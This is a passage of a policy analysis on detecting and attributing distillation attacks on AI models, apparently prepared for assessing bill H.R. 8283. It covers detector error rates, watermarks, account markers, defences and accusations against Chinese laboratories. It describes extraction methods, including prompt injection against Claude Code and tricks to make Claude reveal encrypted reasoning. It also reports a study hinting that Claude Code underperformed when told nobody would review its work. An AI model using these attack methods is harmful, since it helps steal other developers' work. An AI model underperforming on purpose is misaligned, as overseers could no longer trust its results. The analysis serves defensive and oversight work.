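Extraction is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model owner has 10 million accounts and 10,000 of them are extracting. A detector catches 95 per cent of the extracting accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 9,500 extracting accounts and 99,900 innocent ones, so only about 9 per cent of its flags are right. In general,

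$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b \times c}{b \times c + (1 - b) \times f}$$

where $b$ is the share of accounts that extract (here 0.001), $c$ is the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags. When $b$ is tiny, $f$ has to be tiny too.

A second test makes flags much more accurate if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the owner runs the flagged accounts through a test that catches 90 per cent of extracting accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. This leaves 8,550 extracting accounts and 999 innocent ones, so about 90 per cent of the accounts still flagged are extracting. However, the two tests together miss 1,450 extracting accounts.

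Real indicators do not make unrelated mistakes. The innocent accounts that fail the first test are mostly unusual customers, such as evaluation firms and companies running agents overnight, and the same habits make them likely to fail the second. If the second test wrongly flagged 30 per cent of them, the result would be very different:

| Tests used | Extracting accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
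|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 8,550 | 999 | 90% |
| Both, with 30% of the innocent accounts failing again | 8,550 | 29,970 | 22% |

A second test for extraction is more useful if it relies on evidence other than usage. When accounts with a suspicious usage pattern also share a stolen payment card, the card adds more evidence than another measure of usage would, because an innocent habit such as working late can affect several usage measures but does not make a customer more likely to pay with a stolen card.

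In October 2026 Anthropic claimed a false positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent for its newest safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In the example above, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 9,990 false flags. If the detector still caught 95 per cent of the extracting accounts, about half of its flags would be correct. That would be a large improvement, but a flag alone would still not be enough evidence to accuse anybody.

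The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If 0.1 per cent applies to requests and the errors fall at random, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, most customers would probably have none and a few would have many. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the classifier as having two stages. Such systems usually run a check that takes little compute on everything and a more careful one on whatever the first flags, so their combined accuracy depends on how often the two checks make the same mistakes.

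Appeals are a poor way to measure these errors. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3 per cent. Those bans were for all kinds of violations, not only distillation. Some people with a good case move to a competitor without appealing, while others appeal although they know they broke the rules. Owners could learn more by checking the customer's identity, contract and purpose for a random sample of flagged accounts. To estimate how much extraction they miss, they could run mock campaigns against their own models, though this would test only the tricks their staff had thought of. The department could reasonably ask each owner for both results and the unit each error rate refers to.

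### Resemblance between models

If a chatbot from a laboratory in Shanghai introduces itself as Claude, the laboratory may have trained it on Claude's answers. But the chatbot could also have learned to say this from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online. Or the chatbot's website may be passing its customers' questions to Claude, in which case the tester has not reached the laboratory's own model.

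The name is also easy to remove from training data, so its absence does not rule out extraction. NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used prompt injections, which are instructions slipped into a model's input, to try to make Claude Code respond as if it were a MiniMax product. The agencies do not explain why, but a model trained on answers collected that way would tend to call itself a MiniMax model.

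A broader test asks both models the same questions and measures how similar their answers are, including their mistakes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that tests based on similar outputs are not always reliable. *Stemma* (2026) gives one reason: a model can express the same meaning in many ways, and its wording may change with the prompt or with further training. *Stemma* avoids some of this problem by mapping answers onto a fixed set of choices and comparing where the two models' decisions change. For example, a tester might ask each model to label 1,000 borderline film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. *Stemma* reports that this approach separates related models from unrelated ones more consistently than earlier methods.

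A model's resemblance to Claude does not prove extraction, because the public web is full of AI output, including code that programmers wrote with Claude and datasets of model answers that anyone can download. If a developer in Seoul trains a model on public code and forum posts, the model will pick up some of Claude's habits even if the developer has never opened an account. An assessor could allow for this by also testing models that nobody suspects, trained on web text of about the same date. If the Shanghai model resembled Claude far more closely than these models did, ordinary contamination would be a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because the laboratory might have used more of the public datasets.

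An owner that still has its logs could run a narrower test of whether the student trained on the particular answers that suspected accounts received. This test, called membership inference, usually relies on the student assigning unusually high probability to text from its training data. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most such methods did little better than chance on language models' initial training data. Getting the student to repeat an answer word for word is not decisive either, because models often cannot reproduce text they trained on and sometimes produce passages that were not in their training data. Xu and colleagues conclude that companies alleging distillation currently lack statistically grounded ways to prove it.

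### Watermarks that survive training

The alternative is to mark the teacher's answers before anyone collects them. In the scheme that Xu and colleagues build on, the owner holds a secret key. Before the teacher generates each token, software combines the key with the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary as "green", then makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce. A student model trained on the text picks up a weaker form of the same bias.

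To test a student, the owner gives it $n$ different passages and measures how much probability it assigns to green tokens as the next token. If the green list covers a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the student has no connection with the key, the average should be close to $\gamma$. When the observed average $g$ is higher, the probability of getting a result at least that high by chance is no more than

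$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student's average is 52 per cent. With 1,000 passages, $p$ is about 0.45, which is useless as evidence, but with 10,000 it is about 0.0003. So the owner can detect a faint watermark if it can ask enough questions. If the student's weights are public, the owner can read the probabilities directly. Otherwise it has to sample the student's answers and count green tokens, which adds noise.

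A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the teacher's answers worse, since it sometimes forces in a word that does not fit. Xu and colleagues reduce this loss of quality with a proxy, a model that stands in for the unknown student. Their method favours green tokens to which the proxy already assigns high probability, because a student learns those more readily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the $p$-value was 0.01 with their method and 0.09 with the ordinary watermark at the same teacher accuracy. They also found improvements on dialogue and computer code.

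A p-value of 0.01 justifies further investigation but is not enough to name a company. An owner that tested 500 innocent models at that level could expect up to five false alarms. Testing on more passages would help, as would settling the list of suspects before looking at the results.

*TextSeal* (2026) also trained students on watermarked text. Its teacher, with 14 billion weights, wrote out reasoning for 5,000 mathematics problems, and its students had 3 billion weights. Students trained on watermarked reasoning improved about as much as one trained on unmarked reasoning, so a laboratory would probably not notice the watermark from its student's scores. The experiment removed repeated text before testing for the watermark, because counting the same passage many times would make weak evidence look strong.

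*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether a watermark survives when a thief steals a model's weights and distils the model to hide the theft. The watermarked model, or teacher, generated about 20 million tokens of training text by continuing 40,000 passages from the web. The watermark carried over to a student model with a different internal design. But the test also flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than the intended 1 per cent of the time, because the threshold was too lenient for text from distilled models. *WoE Wrote It?* recommends including students of unmarked teachers when setting the threshold. An assessor should ask whether an owner has done this before accepting the owner's stated error rate.

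A mark can also be specific to one subject. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a teacher model that carried a fingerprint in its answers to mathematics questions. Each student model trained on 1,000 examples, and the share of those examples that were mathematics varied between students. The test counted a student as a copy if more than 22 of its answers to 100 mathematics questions showed the fingerprint.

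| Share of marked mathematics in the training data | Fingerprints in 100 mathematics answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 57 |
| 10% | 78 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 89 |
| 60% | 92 |
| 80% | 93 |

Fifty marked examples were enough for detection. The same students showed no fingerprints on general questions, so an owner who asked about the wrong subject would have detected none of them. The clean student's score of zero is encouraging, but it provides little evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag other developers' models.

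All these experiments are much simpler than the cases before Congress. A commercial laboratory may mix the teacher's answers with much more text from other sources, rewrite or filter them, and then train the student further by trial and error. Any of these steps could weaken a mark, and tests on small students trained in a single round don't establish an error rate for a model like Kimi K3. The owner must also have marked the answers when its model generated them, so if Claude's answers carried no watermark in 2024, no later test can find one in a student trained on them.

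### Markers for particular accounts

Even a perfect watermark would not solve the contamination problem if every customer received the same one. Customers would post marked answers on the web, and a student model could learn from them there. Detecting the watermark would prove that the student learned from the teacher's text, but not that the student's developer had queried the teacher.

An owner can test whether a model was trained on its own model's answers by giving a suspected group of accounts answers that nobody else receives. For ten obscure questions, the owner's model might give those accounts a correct solution by an unusual method and give everyone else the usual one. If an unconnected model would choose each unusual method 1 per cent of the time, and its choices were independent, the probability of it using at least four of the ten would be about 2 in a million. The owner would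 also have to check that the answers had not appeared online in the meantime.

This is probably the best available evidence connecting a group of accounts with a finished model. It can fail if the laboratory filters out odd answers or never asks the marked questions. A positive result may also have an innocent or less guilty explanation, because the reseller that ran the accounts may have recorded the answers and sold them to a laboratory that never ordered any queries. To make the result convincing, the owner needs a secure record of which accounts received which marks, dated before it tested the student.

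### How defences change the evidence

Model owners mostly want to stop extraction rather than document it. Some defences destroy evidence of extraction, while others create it. Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on protecting hidden reasoning.

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier part of the conversation and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The API now rejects a request if the instructions, tools or messages sent with a block differ from those that produced it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this check applies to every API account. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, which gives extraction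 operators a reason to buy older accounts.

Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long one or change the tools partway through, so an error from this check is weak evidence of extraction. Some of these developers have had to rewrite their software or let the API discard the reasoning, and discarding it can make the model produce many more tokens.

Another restriction may be more useful to investigators. On several of these models, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. If a new account sends a banned account's block, the API discards the block, and Anthropic has a possible link between the two accounts. But a colleague who continues a shared conversation from their own account would create the same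 link.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If the lower rate held in a real campaign, a million attempts would still recover about 2,000 pieces of reasoning. OpenAI ran the test itself, and real attackers may use methods the test did not include.

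Anthropic makes a larger claim about actual traffic in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), where it says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times quotes the more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The Tribune lists account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries alongside the restrictions on reasoning and the two-stage classifier. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

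The fall is plausible, since the company changed the mechanism attackers had been using. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a day, and Anthropic detected 80 million of them. If it now detects 8 million and misses another 40 million, detected extraction has fallen by 90 per cent but total extraction by only 52 per cent. Distillers can also still train on final answers, which a count of reasoning tokens leaves out. An outside evaluator could test the claim by running its own extraction campaigns against the old and new safeguards.

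Hiding a model's reasoning also helps investigators. Ordinary users cannot see the reasoning or post it online, so if a student model reproduced distinctive passages of it, general web contamination would be a less likely explanation. Contamination is still possible, because datasets of Claude's reasoning have already appeared on Hugging Face. If the new restrictions work, future student models will contain less of this evidence, and assessors will have to rely more on marks in final answers and on records of blocked attempts.

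The agencies advise owners to alter the answers they give suspected distillers by shortening the reasoning, reaching correct answers by different routes or making the style inconsistent. Owners can also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A laboratory that trains on such answers gets a worse student model, and because it has not been blocked, it keeps sending requests that the owner can study. The advisory warns, however, that Chinese companies test the quality of what they collect to detect these countermeasures.

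The owner has to record every defensive change it makes. Otherwise, requests it sent to a weaker model would inflate estimates of what the laboratory obtained, just as a reseller's substitutions do. Random changes in style could also blur a watermark, but deliberate, recorded changes could serve as markers. A single programme can both defend against extraction and help detect it if the people who design the defence also plan the later test.

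Secret alterations do the most harm to customers whom the detector has flagged by mistake. In the example with 10 million accounts, the first test would give 99,900 innocent customers worse answers, and they could not appeal because they would not know their answers had been altered. The advisory recommends telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to a model. This would protect their measurements but would not help ordinary customers, such as a software company.

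Anthropic was more open about its distillation safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), users could see when the safeguards intervened. The company hid a separate set of limits on using Claude to develop competing models, and expected these limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Users have trouble proving that a model has given them worse answers on purpose. unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which Xinya Du told Claude Code that its work would help train a new model and that nobody would review it. Claude Code's success rate at speeding up code for graphics chips fell from 92 to 69 per cent in the first round. In a larger repeat the gap narrowed, and it was unclear whether the success rate had fallen at all. Claude also fixed the planted bug in all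 81 runs of a separate debugging test. Du did not test how Claude responds to actual distillation, but the first result shows how easily a customer could conclude from a small experiment that the model was sabotaging her work. An owner that secretly alters a model's answers should therefore keep a log that an independent auditor can inspect.

### What each method can prove

Under the bill's definition, an assessor has to show purpose and either improper access or a breach of terms. Evidence of coordination helps to show both. Proof that a student model trained on the answers is the most direct evidence of purpose, but it isn't required, because an attempt also counts.

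| Method | Unauthorised access | Coordination | Purpose | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage indicators | Weak | Weak | No | No |
| Account clustering | Strong if the accounts share false details | Strong | No | No |
| Prompt classifiers | No | Only when combined across accounts | Moderate to strong | No |
| Self-naming and similar answers | No | No | No | Weak |
| Watermark in every customer's answers | No | No | No | Strong, but the text may have come from the web |
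| Marker given only to certain accounts | Only with account records | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

A finding is most convincing when its parts rest on different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone uses 600 accounts that share four stolen cards to ask Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and ten markers in Claude's replies later appear in a new model. The cards show fraudulent access under common control, the prompts suggest that somebody wanted training data, and the markers show that the model learned from what those accounts received. Investigators would still need payment records, messages or witnesses to establish whether the model's developer ran the accounts, hired a reseller to do it, or bought the answers afterwards.

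## Which companies are responsible and where the activity originates

A model owner that detects extraction usually sees a group of accounts under false names. Before naming a company to Congress, an assessor has to work out who sent the questions, which company they worked for, and whether that company meant to train a model on the answers. Investigators call this attribution.

### From an account to a training run

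Shared payment cards, synchronised traffic and near-identical prompts can show that one operator (a person or team with a single system for sending questions) is using hundreds of accounts. But a shared card may belong to the supplier of the accounts, who can serve several operators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two large pools of fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who attributed all the requests to Alibaba would have wrongly included those of two competitors.

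Linking an operator to a company often depends on identifying details in the requests. A coding tool, for example, may send the name of the folder a programmer is working in, which may include her name or her employer's. In February 2026 Anthropic used "request metadata", a term it did not explain, to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. A match like this identifies a person, but she may have been running her own experiment or working for a contractor that sells data to several laboratories. The volume of requests helps to rule out a private experiment, since few people would send 3.4 million, the total for Moonshot, for a personal project.

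Relayed requests are better evidence. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' work. Hardly anyone except Moonshot can forward a question that a customer has sent to its model, Kimi. A routing service between the customer and Moonshot could do it, and Anthropic has not explained how it ruled this out. While the relay was running, an investigator could have tested it for a few dollars by opening an account directly with Moonshot, sending Kimi a unique phrase and asking Anthropic whether it had arrived.

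The link from a company to a training run is the hardest to see from outside because the company holds the training records, but timing can help. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could follow the campaign from collection to launch. Developers also reveal some of their training work when they use Claude as a coding assistant, since an engineer who asks Claude to fix a training program has to show it part of the program. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic also states that Claude's reasoning helped to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Alibaba's Qwen. It does not give its grounds, but it may have learned this from similar coding requests.

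Doubt accumulates along the chain. Suppose investigators are 95 per cent sure that one operator ran a group of accounts. If they are right about that, they are 85 per cent sure that the operator worked for Company A. If they are right about that too, they are 80 per cent sure that Company A trained a model on the answers. The probability that the whole accusation is true is

$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.65$$

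Each step looks solid, but there is about one chance in three that the accusation is wrong somewhere.

The bill does not require the whole chain to hold, because it covers attempts. Company A can be an attacker even if it never trained on the answers, provided it collected them for that purpose. The probability that the chain holds as far as the company is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. But a list of six companies, each with that probability, would on average include about one that did not belong.

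Markers given only to certain accounts can skip a link, because they connect the accounts with the training run without identifying the operator.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies express this kind of doubt using Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015. It gives each phrase a range of probabilities. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. Matching phrases cover the range below 45 per cent. On this scale, the accusation against Company A is "very likely" to be right about the company but only "likely" to be right about the training run.

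Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. A bookmaker with years of results may put a horse's chance of winning at 30 per cent and have high confidence in that figure, while someone who has heard a single rumour may think the horse is very likely to win but have low confidence in that judgment. The directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two. It also requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations.

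A finding that followed these rules might read:

> Company A very likely directed the campaign. Confidence in this judgment is moderate because one model owner supplied all the account records. The main alternative explanation is that a contractor collected the answers on its own initiative and sold them to several laboratories.

The directive applies to the intelligence community, which includes the NSA and part of the FBI but not CISA or the Commerce Department. H.R. 8283 does not extend the directive to the assessment. The lead department could adopt it anyway, but would then need to interpret the companies' statements. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the company had "high confidence" that the three laboratories it accused in February had conducted distillation attacks at scale. Anthropic has not published a definition of the phrase, so an official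 cannot assume that the company uses it as an intelligence analyst would.

### The accusations up to February 2026

The earliest accusations concerned DeepSeek. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. Early in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek among other companies.

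OpenAI went further in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. In the passages that Just Security quotes, OpenAI says that DeepSeek's employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation" and used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. This links the activity to the company through its employees, which is a stronger claim than saying that the traffic came from China. But the quoted passages contain no account details, dates or volumes, so an outsider cannot check how OpenAI identified the employees.

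On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning. Google named no company, so this is another reported campaign without an identified attacker.

Anthropic published the first detailed accusations on 23 February. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1 per cent, although DeepSeek was the most prominent of the three in Washington. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a laboratory through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. It did not say which cases, so the outside corroboration could cover MiniMax's 13 million exchanges or only DeepSeek's 150,000.

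None of the three companies replied to Fox News, and TechInformed found no public response from them. Their silence is poor evidence of guilt, since a company may have legal or political reasons not to answer an American accusation. Anthropic sells models that compete with theirs and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. In its February post, it presents the campaigns as an argument for those controls. These interests are a good reason for the department to have someone other than Anthropic examine its logs, though they don't make the logs wrong.

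### The July accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weights model, on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for distilling American models and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

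According to CyberScoop, Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. A model owner would not normally see a rival's internal platform, so the information seems to have come from an informant, an intercept, or engineers who showed the platform's code to an American model while asking for help.

The dates leave Moonshot little time, but they do not rule out the accusation. Anthropic had released Fable only in June, as Nusca (2026) notes in Fortune, so Moonshot had at most 45 days to collect Fable's answers and train on them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Fable almost certainly came too late to affect K3's pretraining, the long first stage of training in which developers build a model's basic abilities. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in post-training, the shorter stage that shapes how a model performs particular tasks.

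Anthropic's report does not confirm the charge. Anthropic wrote in September that exactly one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, but did not say which case. It named only Opus when describing Moonshot's activity, but it described attempts by another Chinese developer, Zhipu, to distil Fable. If that case was Zhipu, the government's information about Moonshot must have come from another source or been mistaken. Congress could ask Anthropic whether its logs show Moonshot collecting answers from Fable before 16 July.

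Moonshot denied the accusation. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the company told Chinese media K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation. The weights are public, so outsiders can examine the architecture, but this will not show what data Moonshot trained on. A model can also improve through both architectural changes and distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

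China's Ministry of Commerce also responded, rejecting the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. These positions are compatible only if the ministry was referring in the second to companies distilling their own models or others they have permission to use.

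### Anthropic and OpenAI in September

By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. Four were new to its list: Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. It gave counts for five of the seven:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
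| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that both were active throughout the three months. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate of collection was more than three times as high.

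The counts also cover different kinds of activity. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, which is close to a textbook case of extraction. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's campaigns included requests from their own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the resulting exchanges. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models through Claude to produce training data, but did not use Claude to answer those customers.

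Anthropic's last two cases are less direct. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors that had obtained them from applications and routing services. This makes SenseTime the first named buyer in a trade that Qian could describe only from developers' accounts. Buying transcripts probably does not count as an extraction attack under the current text of H.R. 8283, so the department might have no basis for listing SenseTime even if Anthropic is right.

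According to the same report, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that the service's purpose is to collect customers' conversations for training. That is plausible, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere. Evidence that MiniMax's engineers received the saved conversations would settle the question.

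OpenAI was more cautious in its statement on 30 September. It said it did not know whether all the operators in the July campaign were a single actor, and it attributed only a "core cluster" of activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link. The company told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. He asked Moonshot for comment, but his article contains no reply.

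The operators replayed encrypted reasoning in a second conversation, but this does not identify Moonshot either. Anthropic saw Moonshot do this to Claude, which supports OpenAI's account, but it also saw DeepSeek do it. OpenAI must have had other evidence pointing to Moonshot, which it could show to the department in confidence.

OpenAI's attribution to "individuals associated with Moonshot" is also weaker than an attribution to Moonshot itself, because the phrase could cover contractors or former staff as well as employees acting on instructions. An assessor should keep OpenAI's wording until better evidence justifies a stronger claim.

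### The advisory, company by company

The September advisory is the only official American document that names several attackers and lists the models each one copied. NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies:

| Company | Period | American models or tools | Models trained or improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | R1 and V3 |
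| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, two Claude models and three Gemini models | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Not named |

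The agencies publish these findings without the evidence for them. The only footnote to the findings on DeepSeek cites the company's technical report as the source for a $5.6 million training cost, which the agencies consider misleading. The agencies describe the Chinese government's awareness as "likely" but attach no likelihood or confidence to their statements about the companies, so a reader cannot tell whether they consider the case against StepFun as strong as the case against DeepSeek.

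None of the six companies replied to The Next Web's article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the allegations and accused the agencies of deliberately attacking China's AI development. He offered no other explanation for the traffic.

Although the evidence is secret, anyone can compare the model names with public release dates. The results for DeepSeek are poor. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the models it supposedly used to train them did not exist by then:

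| Model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek model it could realistically have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | The V3 update of 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | The R1 update of 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | 22 May and 9 July 2025 | V3.1, released 21 August 2025 |
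| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1 at a stretch, or an update that September |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, released 1 December 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has never released models with exactly those names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025, though "GPT-4 Mini" could be GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

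If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list. But it could not have collected answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because neither had been released. Either the collection continued until at least the end of September 2025, or some of the names are wrong. The simplest explanation is that the agencies combined evidence from several periods under one set of dates.

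The list also gives little support to the popular claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying other models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out before R1, but neither is a reasoning model. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model to which commentators compared R1. The agencies may have other evidence about o1, but the list is a weak basis for identifying any American model as the source of R1's reasoning ability.

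The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. M2 supposedly used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. The agencies may have meant M2.1, which MiniMax released in December.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it, and distilling an open-weight model is not an extraction attack under H.R. 8283. The list also includes one model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and as "Nano Banana".

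These mistakes suggest that somebody copied names from several sources, perhaps including Moonshot's own code or documents, without checking them. The sources could still be good, since a file from inside Moonshot listing its teacher models might well include an open-weight one. But the advisory is unreliable on details, so the department should check its dates and model names against the records before using them in a report. The errors could also affect the attack count, because an assessment begun in December 2026 could include anything DeepSeek collected in late 2024, but one begun a month later could not.

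### How well the sources support one another

Eight companies appear on the advisory's list, Anthropic's list or both. The case against Moonshot is the strongest. Anthropic accused it twice and published some of its grounds, and OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a separate campaign. The White House and the three agencies have also accused it. The case against DeepSeek is nearly as strong, with accusations from Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies, as well as Microsoft's earlier observations.

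These accusers may not be independent of one another. Anthropic shares its findings with the government and other AI companies, so the agencies may partly be repeating what Anthropic told them. For example, the agencies and Anthropic both say that Z.AI collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 around the middle of 2026. They could have investigated separately and reached the same result, or both accounts could be based on the same logs.

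The two accounts of Alibaba's activity cover different periods. The agencies describe collection in late 2025, while Anthropic counts exchanges between May and July 2026. Together they suggest that Alibaba did this repeatedly, but neither account confirms the campaign described in the other.

The public evidence against the remaining companies is weaker. MiniMax appears on both lists, and Anthropic published some grounds for accusing it. Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only on Anthropic's list. StepFun appears only in the advisory, which gives no volume of activity and no reason for suspecting it. The public case against StepFun is therefore the weakest of the eight, though the agencies may have strong classified evidence.

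### What "origin" can mean

H.R. 8283 asks which countries the attacks come from, but "come from" has several meanings. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou orders 50,000 answers from a reseller with an office in Singapore. The reseller pays with a card from a Singaporean bank, uses accounts registered to people in Japan and sends the questions to Claude from a server in Tokyo. The laboratory then trains its model in a rented data centre in Malaysia. Each question touches four countries, and an official could truthfully name any of them as the origin:

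| Meaning of origin | Country in the example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit address, which the model owner sees | Japan | A model owner deciding what traffic to block |
| Account registration | Japan | A model owner improving its identity checks |
| Payment | Singapore | Investigators who want records from a bank |
| Reseller's office | Singapore | Diplomats asking a government to act against the reseller |
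| Reseller's servers | Japan | Police who want to seize evidence |
| Commissioning company | China | Officials deciding whom to name or penalise |
| Place of training | Malaysia | Officials controlling access to advanced chips |

The exit address and the server can also be in different countries. An operator in Tokyo might send its traffic through a home internet connection in Ohio, and Anthropic would see an American address.

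Exit addresses, which show where accounts appear to be, are the easiest to count but would mislead Congress most. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to relay its customers' requests, and that most of them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A table based on exit addresses would attribute most of those accounts to these two U.S. partner countries.

Relaying adds another possible origin, the place where someone typed the prompt. A programmer in Berlin might send a prompt to Xiaomi's model through a routing service, and Xiaomi might later replay it to Claude through an account that appears to be in Japan. The programmer would have had nothing to do with the extraction.

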